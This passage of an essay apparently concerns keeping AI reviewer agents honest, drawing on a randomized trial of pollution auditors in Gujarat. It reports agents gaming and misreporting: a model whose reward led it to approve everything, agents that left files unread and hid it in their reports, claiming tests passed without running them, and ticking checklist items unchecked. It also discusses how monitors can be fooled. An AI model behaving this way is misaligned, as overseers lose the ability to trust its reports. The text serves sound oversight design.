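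About half of the 473 factories moved to a new system. The researchers randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, who received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements on unannounced visits, typically within ten days. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

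Near the end of the trial, the colleges repeated measurements in both groups. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit, calculated from the published estimates.

| Audit system | According to the auditors | According to the re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 84.5% | 55.7% |
| New | 66.9% | 61.5% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, auditors under the old system put 73% of readings just below the limit, but re-checks found only 19% there, so the auditors seem to have made up readings rather than measured carelessly.

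Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories in the new system than in the comparison group, although a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that gap. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who faced the harshest penalties, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered. There were too few factories to test each change separately, and some changes might not work alone. Paying auditors centrally would do little if factories could still choose a lenient auditor. Re-checks would be less effective if leniency still brought in customers. Random assignment wouldn't produce honest measurements if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking them.

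Some evidence from within the trial suggests which parts of the new system mattered. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Because all the auditors in the new system got this incentive at the same time, another change that year could have caused the jump. At factories still under the old system, there were also tentative signs that auditors reported more accurately after a recent re-check. Better auditors or extra income can't explain the main result, since the same audit firms reported more honestly in the new system than in the old one during the same period.

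The old system had failed because dishonesty was profitable, and the trial didn't test whether repetition had made auditors worse. The trial's results therefore apply most directly to reviewers that have a reason to approve.

### What could replace pay

Since a language model can't spend a bonus, the closest substitute is a training reward that is higher when the model's verdicts match the results of re-checks. Unlike the reward that led Cohere's model to approve everything, this one would come from outside the model. But it would be only as good as the re-check, and the model might learn what the re-checker tends to miss.

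Without training the model, the developer can still limit the reviewer's authority if re-checks contradict too many of its approvals, by requiring a second review, sending more work to a person, or replacing the model. This doesn't depend on the model caring about the outcome. Telling the reviewer that somebody may re-check its verdicts is easy to try, but the Gujarat auditors had income at stake, so their response is poor evidence that a model would become more careful.

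Random re-checks are good at exposing a reviewer that is often wrong. If a reviewer wrongly approves ten items and the developer re-checks 20% of approvals, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Re-checks are much worse at measuring gradual decay when faults are rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 reviews, the reviewer at first approved 865 items, of which 10 were faulty. After it became more reluctant to flag items, it approved 959, of which 25 were faulty. Re-checking a fifth of the approvals would find about two faults in the first period and five in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Planting 39 faults would measure the change better than nearly 200 re-checks, though the re-checks would also find real faults that somebody could repair.

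The re-checker also has to be able to find the fault. The engineering colleges measured the pollution again rather than just rereading the auditors' reports. A second language model that reads the first one's verdict and agrees is a much weaker check, particularly if both models tend to miss the same faults.

### Requiring evidence for every approval

A developer can also reject any approval that comes without evidence, such as test results, a screenshot or a list of the files the agent read. Approving without checking then takes more work, and a later reviewer has something to examine.

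But the Gujarat auditors also had to submit evidence. The rules required a standard report with readings from three visits, and auditors could lose their licence for false readings. They still routinely filled in the form with numbers just under the limit, and the regulator, which distrusted the reports, reviewed them mostly as a formality.

An agent can do the same with almost no effort, because writing that all tests passed takes fewer steps than running them. In Tosato's experiment, most of the agents that left files unread gave reports that hid this. Evidence is more convincing when the software records it without the agent's help. The software can attach the test output, confirm that the tests ran on the latest version, and compare the files the agent claims to have read with the record of those it opened.

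Even an accurate record shows only that a step took place. An agent can open every file and notice nothing. Becker and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in experiments where an eye tracker showed people which parts of an image they hadn't yet looked at. The people didn't search more thoroughly, and they kept missing rare targets. Forcing them to wait before answering didn't solve the problem either.

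Asking for a specific judgment may help more than asking for proof of effort. Robinson and colleagues had their models estimate, before acting, how much the advised action would help or harm the goal. On average, the estimates were negative for harmful advice and positive for helpful advice, although the models had often followed the harmful advice when not asked for an estimate. When software combined these estimates with a rule for when to trust the adviser, the models regained roughly the success rate they had without advice, while keeping much of the benefit of good advice. For self-review, this suggests asking the agent for the most likely fault and its probability, and having software withhold approval if that probability exceeds a set limit. The experiment used only 24 tasks and concerned advice from others, so the idea still needs testing on an agent's own work.

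Checklists turn a vague request to review the work into specific questions. An external checklist worked very well in the small code-audit experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, but it covered the same requirements that decided whether a run succeeded, so the test was close to the best case for a checklist. Checklists used in practice will omit some faults, and an agent that works through one carefully may have no reason to look for anything else.

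An agent can also start ticking checklist items without checking them. If an item has passed 200 times in a row, the fault may be extremely rare, or the agent may have stopped looking for it. The developer can test which is true by planting that fault. If the agent catches it, the developer has some reason to keep the item or have it checked less often. If the agent ticks the item anyway, the developer can replace it with an automatic test where one exists.
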